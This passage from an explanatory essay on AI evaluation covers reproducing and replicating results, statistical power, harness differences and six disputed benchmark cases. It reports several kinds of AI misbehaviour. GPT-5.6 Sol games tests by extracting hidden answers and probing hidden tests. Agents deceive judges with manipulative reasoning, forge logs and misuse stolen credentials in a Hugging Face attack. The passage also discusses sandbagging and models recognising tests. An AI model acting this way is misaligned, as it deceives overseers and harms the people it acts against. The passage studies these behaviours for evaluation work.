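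*Gaming the Judge* (2026) compared two web-browsing agents that completed almost the same share of their tasks. AI judges overestimated the success of the agent whose reasoning was confident and manipulative by 20 to 23 percentage points. Some of the judges, such as GPT-4o, are old, and current models may be harder to fool. But GPT-5.6 Sol's charitable account of the stolen credentials seems to show the same weakness.

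### Safeguards and their gaps

The easiest precaution is to withhold the builder's verdict, the agent's closing message and the author's identity from the reviewer. The transcript will still contain the agent's reasons for each step, so whoever runs the review might show the actions first and the reasoning later. Withholding this information does not make a poor judge competent, though. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, GPT-4o did little better than chance on a second benchmark, AppWorld, where the judges saw only a list of the agent's commands.

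The reviewer needs the finished work (the *artefact*) and the *specification*, which sets out what the work was supposed to do. Providing the specification may have a drawback, however. In Song's results, Claude scored 23.8 in a fresh session when it also had the original request and 28.6 without it, although the difference could be due to chance. A reviewer with a list of requirements may check little else, so it is worth running one review with the specification and another without. If the specification is wrong, every reviewer that relies on it can repeat the error.

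For each finding, the reviewer should supply a check that others can run, such as a failing test or a command that retrieves the relevant log entry. This exposes invented findings and harmful corrections. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, reviewers sometimes broke a correct program, and tests they had not seen revealed the damage. But a runnable check can't reveal faults that the reviewer failed to report, and no test can answer a question such as why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Agents can also forge log entries, as they did in the Hugging Face attack.

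To estimate how many faults a reviewer misses, evaluators can plant known faults in the material and count how many it finds. If it finds 16 out of 20, its estimated miss rate is 20 per cent, but with so few faults the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 44 per cent. Similarly, OpenAI looked up the exact times of 20 agent actions, and the Hugging Face investigators used them to test their method for estimating the times of the rest.

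Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. They can also hide a reviewer's bias towards its own work, since Khullar and colleagues' monitors did well on other models' patches and worse on their own. Song's scoring program counted genuine errors that nobody had planted as false alarms, and it could credit a reviewer that pointed to the right line but described the wrong problem.

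Finally, people should check a random sample of the AI reviewer's work, including items that it cleared. If they check only what it flagged, they will find its false alarms but not its misses. Suppose an AI reviewer clears 1,000 transcripts, and ten of them contain serious misconduct. A person who reads 50 at random has only about a 40 per cent chance of opening at least one of the ten. Even then, she may not recognise the misconduct, because short extracts from these transcripts are hard to interpret without much of the surrounding text, as the Hugging Face investigators found.

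## What makes a test able to settle a disagreement

Suppose a builder runs its agent on 200 hard coding jobs and publicly reports that it strayed outside its task in 10 of them. A reviewer runs 200 jobs of the same kind and publicly reports 18, and each thinks the other's test is faulty. A further test can settle this only if either side could run it and get the same result, and if both agree beforehand what each possible result would mean.

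### Repeating, reproducing and replicating

A team *repeats* a test when it runs its own test again unchanged. A second team *reproduces* the result if it gets the same answer using the first team's materials, and *replicates* it if it does so using its own. A reviewer who borrows the builder's jobs and harness is trying to reproduce the 5 per cent, while one who writes new jobs and builds a new harness is trying to replicate it. These definitions follow *Artifact Review and Badging*, the Association for Computing Machinery's rules for checking published research.

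Other people use "reproduce" and "replicate" differently. ACM itself had the two terms the other way round until its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020). The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducing as getting consistent results from the same data and code, and replicating as getting them from new data. Under those definitions, running the builder's harness again could count as either, depending on whether the "data" are the jobs or the transcripts.

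In analytical chemistry, as Plesser (2018) explains, *repeatability* is the precision that one person gets from several measurements in quick succession, and *reproducibility* is the precision across different people and laboratories. Chemists connect the two with an equation:

total variance = variance within a laboratory + variance between laboratories

The same reasoning applies to the straying agent. Extra runs average out the variation within each side's results, but they don't remove the effect of a difference between the two harnesses.

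ACM's definitions also require agreement only "with stated precision". This matters for language models because a test that produces 10 cases in 200 runs is unlikely to produce exactly 10 when repeated. If the true rate is 5 per cent, any count from 4 to 16 would be unremarkable.

### What both sides have to fix

The National Academies found that several large efforts to reproduce computed results failed more than half the time, mainly because the original researchers did not supply enough detail. Most of the items below come from *Best Practice* (2026) and *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). The first is by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, and the second is by OpenAI.

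| Item | What to record | How it could cause a false disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact version, date, and the company whose servers run it | One server runs a compressed copy |
| Harness | Exact version of the code, how it handles memory and errors | One harness retries failed steps |
| Prompts | Full text, including standing instructions | One prompt forbids leaving the folder |
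| Tools | Every tool, permission and network connection | Only one side's agent can send email |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, reasoning effort | One side used a lower effort |
| Attempts | Number per job, and how they combine into a score | One side reports an average, the other the worst of five |
| Limits | Steps, tokens, time and money | A longer run offers more chances to stray |
| Scoring rule | Criteria, and the version and prompt of any grading model | Only one side counts folder listings |
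| Exclusions | Every dropped run, and why | One side drops crashes |

The rule for combining attempts can change a score a lot. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran one coding agent ten times on 500 tasks. On average, it solved 34.4 per cent of them in a single attempt. From the same runs, they estimated that it would solve 52.9 per cent at least once in five attempts and 15.5 per cent in all five.

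Exclusions are easier to overlook. In *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026), 229 of 3,240 runs on one model produced no usable plan, and such failures were more common under some conditions than others. The researchers therefore calculated the results three ways: without the failed runs, with all of them counted as harmless, and with all of them counted as successful attacks. If 8 of the reviewer's 200 runs had crashed, these calculations would give straying rates of 9.4, 9 and 13 per cent, respectively.

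Neither the network nor OpenAI gives full guidance on testing whether an agent stays on task. The network's guidance doesn't cover tests of how models tend to behave, and OpenAI leaves open how outsiders should run them. OpenAI notes that a harness built for longer work may change which kinds of unintended behaviour appear.

### Why identical runs differ

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it usually picks one partly at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how often the software picks a less likely token. Identical runs often give different text even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token.

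Rounding is part of the reason a model can answer the same question differently in two runs. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the total. In a common 16-bit format, adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 and then 1 gives about 1.008, but adding 0.0016 and 1 and then 0.0027 gives exactly 1. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* that such differences can change a model's words. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In another, "have" was ahead by 0.01 of a percentage point, and the two answers differed from that word on.

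Yuan and colleagues tried 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size (how many requests the computer handles together). At temperature zero, a small reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the combinations. Calculating with 32-bit numbers removed the variation on that test, but people who rent a model from a company usually can't choose its number format. They also can't control the batch size, which changes with the number of other customers. Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by Willison (2025), considers these changes in batch size the main reason hosted models give varying answers.

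Small differences between an agent's runs grow because each action affects what the agent sees next. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points across ten runs with the same setup, and setting the temperature to zero did not help.

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They tested six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. The typical standard deviation between identical runs (0.0107 on their quality scale) was larger than the gap between the best and worst pairings' averages (0.0095). When they compared two pairings on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44 per cent of the time.

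Testers can remove some of this variation. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, suggest recording the replies from websites, databases and other tools, then replaying them in later runs. This works only until the agent asks for something that nobody recorded.

### Whether the gap is real

If the two set-ups really produced straying at the same rate, the best estimate of that rate would be 28 in 400, or 7 per cent. The standard error of the difference between two samples of 200 would be

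√(0.07 × 0.93 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.0255

or about 2.6 percentage points. The observed gap of 4 points is about 1.6 standard errors (*z* ≈ 1.6). Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 12 per cent of the time (*p* ≈ 0.12), so by the usual 5 per cent standard the results don't establish a difference. They don't establish agreement either. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap runs from the reviewer's rate being 1 point lower than the builder's to its being 9 points higher. Neither side has refuted the other.

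Suppose both sides agree that a true difference between 5 and 9 per cent would affect the decision to release the model. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it (80 per cent *power*), each side needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.09 × 0.91) / (0.09 − 0.05)² ≈ 635 runs

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80 per cent. With 200 runs each, the chance of detecting the difference was only about 35 per cent. Distinguishing a rate of 5 per cent from a rate of 7 per cent would take about 2,200 runs each.

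The two sides should choose a gap that matters to the decision rather than the one they have just seen. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions against calculating a test's power from its own result, because this treats a noisy outcome as if it had been the target.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, but repeated attempts at the same job are not. *CatchBench* (2026), for example, had 660 runs from 165 tasks, each attempted by four models, so treating the runs as independent would have made the results look too precise. If the reviewer's 200 runs were four attempts at each of 50 jobs, with a correlation of 0.5 between attempts at the same job, they would carry as much information as 200 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 80 independent runs. Adding jobs would help her more than adding attempts. If both sides use the same jobs, they can also compare results job by job, which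 removes the variation caused by some jobs being more tempting than others.

### Agreeing on the test before running it

The builder and reviewer start by writing down, in one sentence, a claim that the builder asserts and the reviewer denies. They might write, "On the agreed list of hard coding jobs, with these permissions and at maximum effort, this version strays in about 5 per cent of runs, whichever side tests it."

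Next, each side writes down what result would change its mind. The builder might agree to withdraw the sentence if the reviewer again finds a significantly higher rate. The reviewer might agree to withdraw her objection if new runs rule out a gap as large as 4 points. If either side can't name such a result, more runs won't settle the disagreement.

They can turn these answers into a decision rule. Each side will do one new run of each of 640 jobs. If the reviewer's rate is higher and the gap is significant at the 5 per cent level, the builder withdraws the claim. If the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap lies below 4 points, the reviewer withdraws her objection. Otherwise, they publish both figures and call the question unresolved.

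The International Network calls this advance commitment *preregistration* and recommends that evaluators document, review and approve their plans before they begin work with the model. The builder and reviewer exclude their first 400 runs, because those results prompted the disagreement. They also agree not to stop early when the totals favour one of them. Checking for significance at five evenly spaced points raises the false alarm rate from 5 per cent to about 14 per cent.

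Each side can do a few trial runs to catch faults, as long as it labels those runs and keeps them out of the total. Both sides then run the test over the same few days, in case the model changes, and keep the graders' records and every transcript, including those of crashed runs.

### Crossing harnesses and scoring rules

Suppose the builder counts 32 cases in its 640 runs and the reviewer counts 58 in her 640. The gap is now significant (*z* ≈ 2.8), so the builder has to withdraw its claim that the rate is 5 per cent no matter who runs the test. But they still don't know why their figures differ.

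In a *crossed design*, the two sides combine each harness with each scoring rule. This takes no further runs, because each side can apply its rule to the other's saved transcripts. In this invented example, they get the following counts out of 640.

| | Builder's scoring rule | Reviewer's scoring rule |
|---|---|---|
| Builder's harness | 32 (5.0%) | 36 (5.6%) |
| Reviewer's harness | 53 (8.3%) | 58 (9.1%) |

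Most of the gap of 26 cases comes from the harness. Changing only the harness adds 21 or 22 cases, while changing only the scoring rule adds 4 or 5. The builder and reviewer can read the few transcripts they marked differently to see where their scoring rules differ. The comparison between harnesses is less certain because it involves different runs, but a difference of 21 would be unlikely by chance (*p* ≈ 0.02).

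If the table had instead shown 32, 33, 34 and 58, neither the harness nor the scoring rule would explain much by itself. This could happen if only the reviewer's harness let the agent see neighbouring folders and only her rule counted listing them.

So far, each side has run only its own harness, so the two sets of runs differ in more than the harness. Each side should also run some jobs in the other's harness. If the builder's harness gives 5 per cent when the builder runs it and 9 per cent when the reviewer does, something other than the harness is causing the difference, perhaps the copy of the model that each side reached.

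If the harness is causing the disagreement, the builder and the reviewer can change one part of it at a time. Suppose the builder's harness stops each job after 20 minutes and the reviewer's stops it after two hours. They rerun the reviewer's harness with a 20-minute limit, and the rate falls to about 5 per cent. Both original figures were then right for their own time limits, and a customer who plans to let the agent work for hours should use the reviewer's.

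### Missing models, secret questions and cost

The model that the two sides tested may no longer exist in the same form. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the version of each agent and the name of each model, but the companies hosting the models could still change the software behind those names. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators keep access to the old version. Without that access, the two sides can still re-mark old transcripts, which may settle an argument about scoring but not one about the harness.

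A builder can't reproduce a result from test questions it isn't allowed to see. But both the International Network and OpenAI favour private questions, because a model may have learned the answers to public ones in training. America's standards agency, NIST, has started a programme that tests models on data they can't have seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. To help settle a disagreement over private questions, a third party could hold them and run both sides' harnesses on them. The owner of the questions could also publish a digital fingerprint of the file in advance, so that everyone could later confirm it hadn't changed.

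The cost of 640 runs varies widely. At list prices, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimated that the same job on the same model cost $0.08 with one agent and $1.86 with another, mostly because the first reused more of its earlier computation. At those rates, 640 runs would cost about $50 or $1,200. Long tasks cost far more. OpenAI describes hacking tests by the AI Security Institute that allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and performance was still improving at that limit. If every run used the full allowance, 640 runs would use 64 billion tokens, more than twice as many as Bjarnason and colleagues used for all 60,000 of their runs. If the two sides can't afford enough runs, they can agree to look only for a larger gap.

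### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that somebody is testing it. Apollo Research checked whether GPT-5.5 would *sandbag*, or deliberately do badly, when it had reason to think a high score could block its release. According to OpenAI, the model still answered correctly, but in 52 per cent of these samples its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested. None of the samples from the comparison versions showed such signs.

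Those figures cover only suspicions that the model wrote down. The International Network warns that a model may recognise a test without writing that down, and that nobody yet has a settled way to measure this. A builder and a reviewer could therefore agree on how often an agent strays in tests and still not know how often it strays in real work.

The two sides' figures could even differ because the agent recognizes one test as a test. If the builder's harness looks artificial and the reviewer's looks like an ordinary office computer, the agent may behave better in the builder's. With the crossed design, the two sides could trace the gap to the harness but not explain it. They can search the transcripts for signs that the agent suspected a test and report how often they find them. They can also make the jobs more realistic or, if the reviewer has access to the builder's logs of real use,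 compare the results with those logs.

### A flawed test can be repeated perfectly

The National Academies note that if an error in a program goes unnoticed, anyone who runs the program again may get the same wrong answer. A harness with no network connection will produce zero intrusions whether it is run 200 times or 640. Replication with separate materials offers more protection, but two teams can make the same mistake, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did. One failed replication does not prove the original finding wrong, because the second team may have made the error.

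Scoring can be consistently wrong too. According to OpenAI, METR first estimated GPT-5.4's *time horizon* at about 13 hours. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model can complete at a given success rate. People then read the runs and found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting loopholes. When METR stopped counting those, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Another team using the original scoring could well have got 13 hours again.

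A sound result may also apply only to the cases tested, and repeating the test won't show whether it applies to others. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's experiment, the agents improved the flight-delay program using data from 2005 and 2006. When the researchers tried the finished programs on flights from 2007, only a third of the improvement remained.

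## Six disputed results and what further testing showed

In the example of the straying agent, the builder and reviewer agreed beforehand what each result would mean. This rarely happens in public disputes. One party publishes a number, another publishes a lower one, and the argument about why the numbers differ starts afterwards.

Two results can conflict because the sides tested different systems, or ran the same system under different conditions, in different harnesses or with different scoring rules. The test may also be faulty, or the reviewer may have made a mistake. It makes sense to check for these causes in roughly that order, because comparing version names takes minutes and auditing a test can take months. Each of the six cases below illustrates one cause, though several involve more than one.

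### Different systems: Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

LMArena is a website where visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings like those used in chess. If one model's rating is *d* points above another's, it should win about 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their contests, so a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 per cent.

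In April 2025, users questioned the LMArena rating of Llama 4 Maverick, a model that Meta had just released for anyone to download. Meta's launch announcement had advertised a rating of 1417, but that rating was for "an experimental chat version" (Willison, 2025). In a statement that Willison reproduces, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to please human voters. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the contests. In them, the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with a lot of emoticons, according to The Decoder (2025).

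LMArena then tested the downloadable version by the same voting method. It ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a user who found it in 32nd place. The change of model is the obvious explanation for the drop, since the site and the voting method were the same.

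The new ranking settled whether the advertised rating applied to the model people could download. It didn't show how much of the experimental version's success came from better answers rather than formatting. To find out, somebody would have to remove the formatting from both versions' answers and ask people to vote again.

The votes also could not establish whether Meta meant to mislead people. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena's rules did not expressly forbid customised versions, and that the model's full name on the site included the word "Experimental". But Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later said that the company had fudged the Llama 4 results, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The ranking is now out of date, since LMArena changed its policy after the dispute and Meta's newer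 models belong to a different family, Muse Spark.

### Different conditions: o3 on FrontierMath

When OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, it reported a score of 25.2 per cent (The Decoder) on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark it had paid for. OpenAI released o3 the following April. Epoch AI, which built the benchmark and had kept the right to publish its own results, tested the released model and got about 10 per cent (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*).

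Chance can't explain a gap this large. Epoch's test had 290 problems, so 10 per cent is about 29 correct answers. If OpenAI used the 180 problems that existed when it announced o3, its score was equivalent to about 45 correct answers. The two rates are more than four standard errors apart.

BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports Epoch's possible explanations for the gap. OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, given the model more computing time for each problem, or tested it on the older set of 180 problems. The change of problems could explain only part of the gap. If the larger set contained all 180 older problems and the December model had failed all 110 added problems, it would still have scored 45 out of 290, or about 16 per cent.

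The model had also changed. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that had tested o3 on its own puzzles before release, said the public o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and products. It also said every version on sale used less computing power than the one it had tested, and it relabelled its earlier results as "preview". Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released model for speed and everyday use, so its benchmark results might differ from December's.

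In this case, therefore, both the systems and the test conditions differed. Epoch's run showed that the model customers were getting did not score 25 per cent under Epoch's test conditions. It did not refute OpenAI's December result, because outsiders could not obtain the December model or reproduce the amount of computing used for that result. It is still unclear how much of the gap came from the model and how much from the extra computing. OpenAI could find out by running the December model, if it still has it, at the released model's settings.

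Both scores are now very out of date. In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claims that the model scored 98 per cent on the corrected edition of FrontierMath's hardest tier. Current figures can also change after publication. According to TNW, a rival model's FrontierMath score in the same post fell from 87.8 per cent to 78 and then settled at 83. Anyone comparing two reports of a score should save a dated copy of each.

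### Different harnesses: GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games that ARC Prize designed to test how well a model learns something new. The model gets no instructions, so it has to work out the controls and the goal from its own moves. It scores higher if it needs few moves compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize published scores of 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on the same private games.

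The dispute had begun in July, when OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's staff looked at some of the model's attempts and found two reasons for its poor play, described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters.

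OpenAI changed both of these things. Its version of the harness kept the private reasoning and, when the record grew too long, replaced it with a summary, a technique called *compaction*. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with about a sixth as much output. OpenAI reports a score only for the two changes together, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

OpenAI also could not fairly claim to have beaten Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2 per cent on the private games in ARC Prize's harness, because OpenAI's result came from different games and a different harness.

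François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted much of OpenAI's argument about the harness. He ruled out harnesses built specifically for the benchmark but allowed general settings that any customer could use, if testers reported them along with the cost. His reply appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. When Astra came out, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. The "Standard" harness lets a model carry forward any notes it writes, and the "Provider Adapter" harness also uses OpenAI's reasoning storage and compaction. The table gives the scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

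| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

This design crosses harness with reasoning effort instead of scoring rule. Changing the harness adds 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. Reasoning effort matters a great deal in the Standard harness but hardly at all in the other, where the model gets nearly everything right regardless. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so the small differences in the right-hand column may be noise. In the left-hand column, the model oddly scores higher with no reasoning than with a little. That could also be noise, although a gap of nearly 18 points would be large for noise.

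The table shows that Astra's two scores came from different harnesses. Both are correct, but a score from one harness shouldn't be compared with a score from the other. TNW admits it made this mistake when it compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent to Sol's 7.8, which is still a large improvement.

A score near 100 per cent is also weak evidence of which model is better. Strands Agents, a harness vendor, claims 99.95 per cent for Claude Opus 5, which officially scored 30.2, but ARC Prize used a different harness for Astra. If the claim is right, though, an older model can also finish the games with enough help, and the Standard harness gives a more useful comparison of the two models.

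ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which harness should count, and more runs won't settle that. ARC Prize thinks a truly general AI should be able to manage with the Standard harness, while OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings its customers use. ARC Prize now reports both scores with labels, and says that Astra's results do not make it artificial general intelligence.

### Different scoring: GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

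METR published three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June 2026: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. All three came from the same runs and differed only in how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

To estimate a time horizon, METR gives a model software tasks that take people anywhere from seconds to many hours. It then fits a curve to the results, which has roughly the form

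chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. The longest tasks have a strong influence on *h* for a capable model, because they are the only ones it often fails.

METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR (2026) had tested in its usual harness. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In another, it slipped code into its trial submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

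Suppose a model makes six attempts at a task that takes a person 20 hours. It succeeds honestly once, cheats three times and fails twice. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 1 in 6, or 17 per cent. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 4 in 6, or 67 per cent. If METR discards the runs with cheating, the rate is 1 in 3, or 33 per cent, but this assumes that the model would have done as well on those runs as on the rest. A model may well cheat most when it is stuck, in which case the rate would be too high.

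| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because discarding the runs with cheating left no data for several of the long tasks. METR also explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it regards any estimate above 16 hours from this set of tasks as unreliable. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

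People at METR check the runs that its software flags as possible cheating, so outsiders with the transcripts could dispute individual decisions. But even if everyone agreed on which runs involved cheating, the three estimates would still be far apart. Someone who wants to know how much honest programming the model can do should count cheating as failure, while someone worried about what it could achieve by any means has a reason to count at least some of it as success, since finding a way into the hidden tests also takes skill.

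METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, so the conclusion is less independent than the time horizon would have been. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat. Closing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks would leave fewer disputed runs, but it would measure the model under new conditions, so it wouldn't show which of the old figures was right.

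METR has since changed the test. On 20 November 2026 it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, such as designing a new AI evaluation. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Tasks like these may be harder to cheat on, but they bring back the problem of getting people to agree on a mark.

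### A faulty test: SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The model receives a description of a bug or missing feature and the project's code, then writes a patch. The patch counts as working if it passes automatic tests, most of them written for the original human repair. OpenAI released the set in 2024 after paying developers to remove unfair problems from an older collection, and for a while nearly every AI builder quoted its models' scores on it.

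On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. It had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4 per cent) had tests that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. In 49 of these problems, the tests required details a programmer could not have known, such as the name of a helper function that the description never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

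People found this fault by reading the description, the patch and the test side by side and asking whether a competent programmer who saw only the description could have passed the test. Rerunning a model would not have exposed it. The benchmark is public, so a reviewer who doubts any of the 82 problems can check it the same way.

The 82 problems are 16.4 per cent of the full set. If no solution based on the description alone could pass their tests, the highest honest score would be 83.6 per cent, and small differences between models near that level would mean very little. The 59.4 per cent figure doesn't apply to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that models had failed. For the same reason, the audit was unlikely to catch tests that passed bad patches.

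OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training and could sometimes recite parts of the original repair. This exposure raises scores, while overly strict tests lower them, so adding back the 82 problems is not enough to correct an old score. A model might even have passed some of the unfair tests because it remembered the right function name.

A company that builds models has an interest in blaming the test when they fail, so it matters that people outside OpenAI can inspect the evidence. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" on 3 September on its page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). The audit established that many of the tests were unfair, but not how well the models would have done on fair ones. Measuring that would take a new set of problems that the models hadn't already seen.

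### A reviewer in error: *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, six researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study of "reasoning" models from other companies. They gave the models increasingly hard puzzles and reported that beyond a certain difficulty, their accuracy collapsed to zero. Many readers took this as proof that the models only appeared to reason.

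In one of the puzzles, several actors, each with an agent, have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. The Apple researchers included such cases and marked the models' answers as failures.

The best-known objection came in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Alex Lawsen, who listed the AI model Claude Opus as his co-author. Besides the impossible crossings, it criticised the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of *n* discs takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, so 15 discs take at least 32,767. At about ten tokens per move, writing out the solution would take over 300,000 tokens, several times more than the models were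 allowed.

But this argument doesn't work for the smaller stacks. Eight discs take only 255 moves, or about 2,500 tokens at the same rate, so a model that fails there has not run out of room. The critique also contained mathematical errors, and Lawsen later said he had written it as a joke. Both the review and the best-known reply to it were partly wrong.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) re-ran the two disputed puzzles. When given only solvable river crossings, a model could handle more than 100 pairs. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a puzzle of that size needs a boat that holds at least four, which lets one pair ferry the others across one pair at a time. On the Tower of Hanoi, the researchers let the model give its solution in stages, which removed most of the problem with length, but it still began to make mistakes at around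 eight discs.

A proof settled the river crossing dispute by showing that the puzzle had no solution, so no model could have solved it. The Tower of Hanoi result partly held up, because the limit on output did not cause all of the failures. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) later described a system that solved the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes more than a million moves. The system split the work into single moves and chose each one by a vote among repeated answers. However, the researchers supplied the strategy, so the experiment tested whether a system could carry out a plan reliably rather than whether a model could devise one.

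These results cover models from 2025 or earlier and are a poor guide to current ones. In ARC-AGI-3, a different and less familiar kind of puzzle, Astra used fewer moves than the typical human player on 96 per cent of levels in the Provider Adapter harness. That doesn't correct the flaws in the Apple study, but anyone citing the collapse as a fact about today's models would first have to rerun the solvable puzzles on them.

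### Which disputes testing settled

Further work settled the factual questions about Maverick's rating, the unfair tests in SWE-bench Verified and the impossible river crossings. In the Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol cases, it showed only that the disagreement was about the choice of harness or scoring rule. Epoch established how well the released o3 could do in Epoch's own test, but not why OpenAI's earlier figure was so much higher.

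| Cause | Diagnostic test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Different systems (Llama 4 Maverick) | Put the released version through the same test | It ranked far lower, so the advertised rating did not apply to it |
| Different conditions (o3) | Run one version at both computing settings and on the same problems | Epoch tested only the released version, and the cause of the gap remains unknown |
| Different harnesses (GPT-6 Astra) | Run the same model in both harnesses at each level of effort | The harness explained the gap, and both scores stand |
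| Different scoring (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Apply each scoring rule to the same transcripts | The estimate ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, with no robust figure |
| Faulty test (SWE-bench Verified) | Have people check whether the tests reject correct solutions | At least 82 of the 500 problems had unfair tests, and the models' true scores are unknown |
| Reviewer in error (*The Illusion of Thinking*) | Prove that each puzzle has a solution, then re-run those that do | The river-crossing failures fell away, but some of the Tower of Hanoi failures remained |

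## Disagreements that a test cannot settle

In the disputes over GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, everybody accepted the numbers but disagreed about which ones to use. Such disagreements are more common when a builder combines many results into one judgement about a disaster that hasn't happened. A reviewer can accept all the evidence and still think the risk is higher than the builder does. Or the two may agree on the risk but disagree about how sure anyone needs to be before a release. They may also disagree about which records the reviewer can see, which prevents her from gathering the evidence.

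### What the evidence means

In October 2025 Anthropic published a trial *risk report*, a builder's written argument for how high a particular risk from its system is. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) examined sabotage by the company's own models, such as planting a hidden weakness in code for a later model to exploit. It concluded that the risk of models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible".

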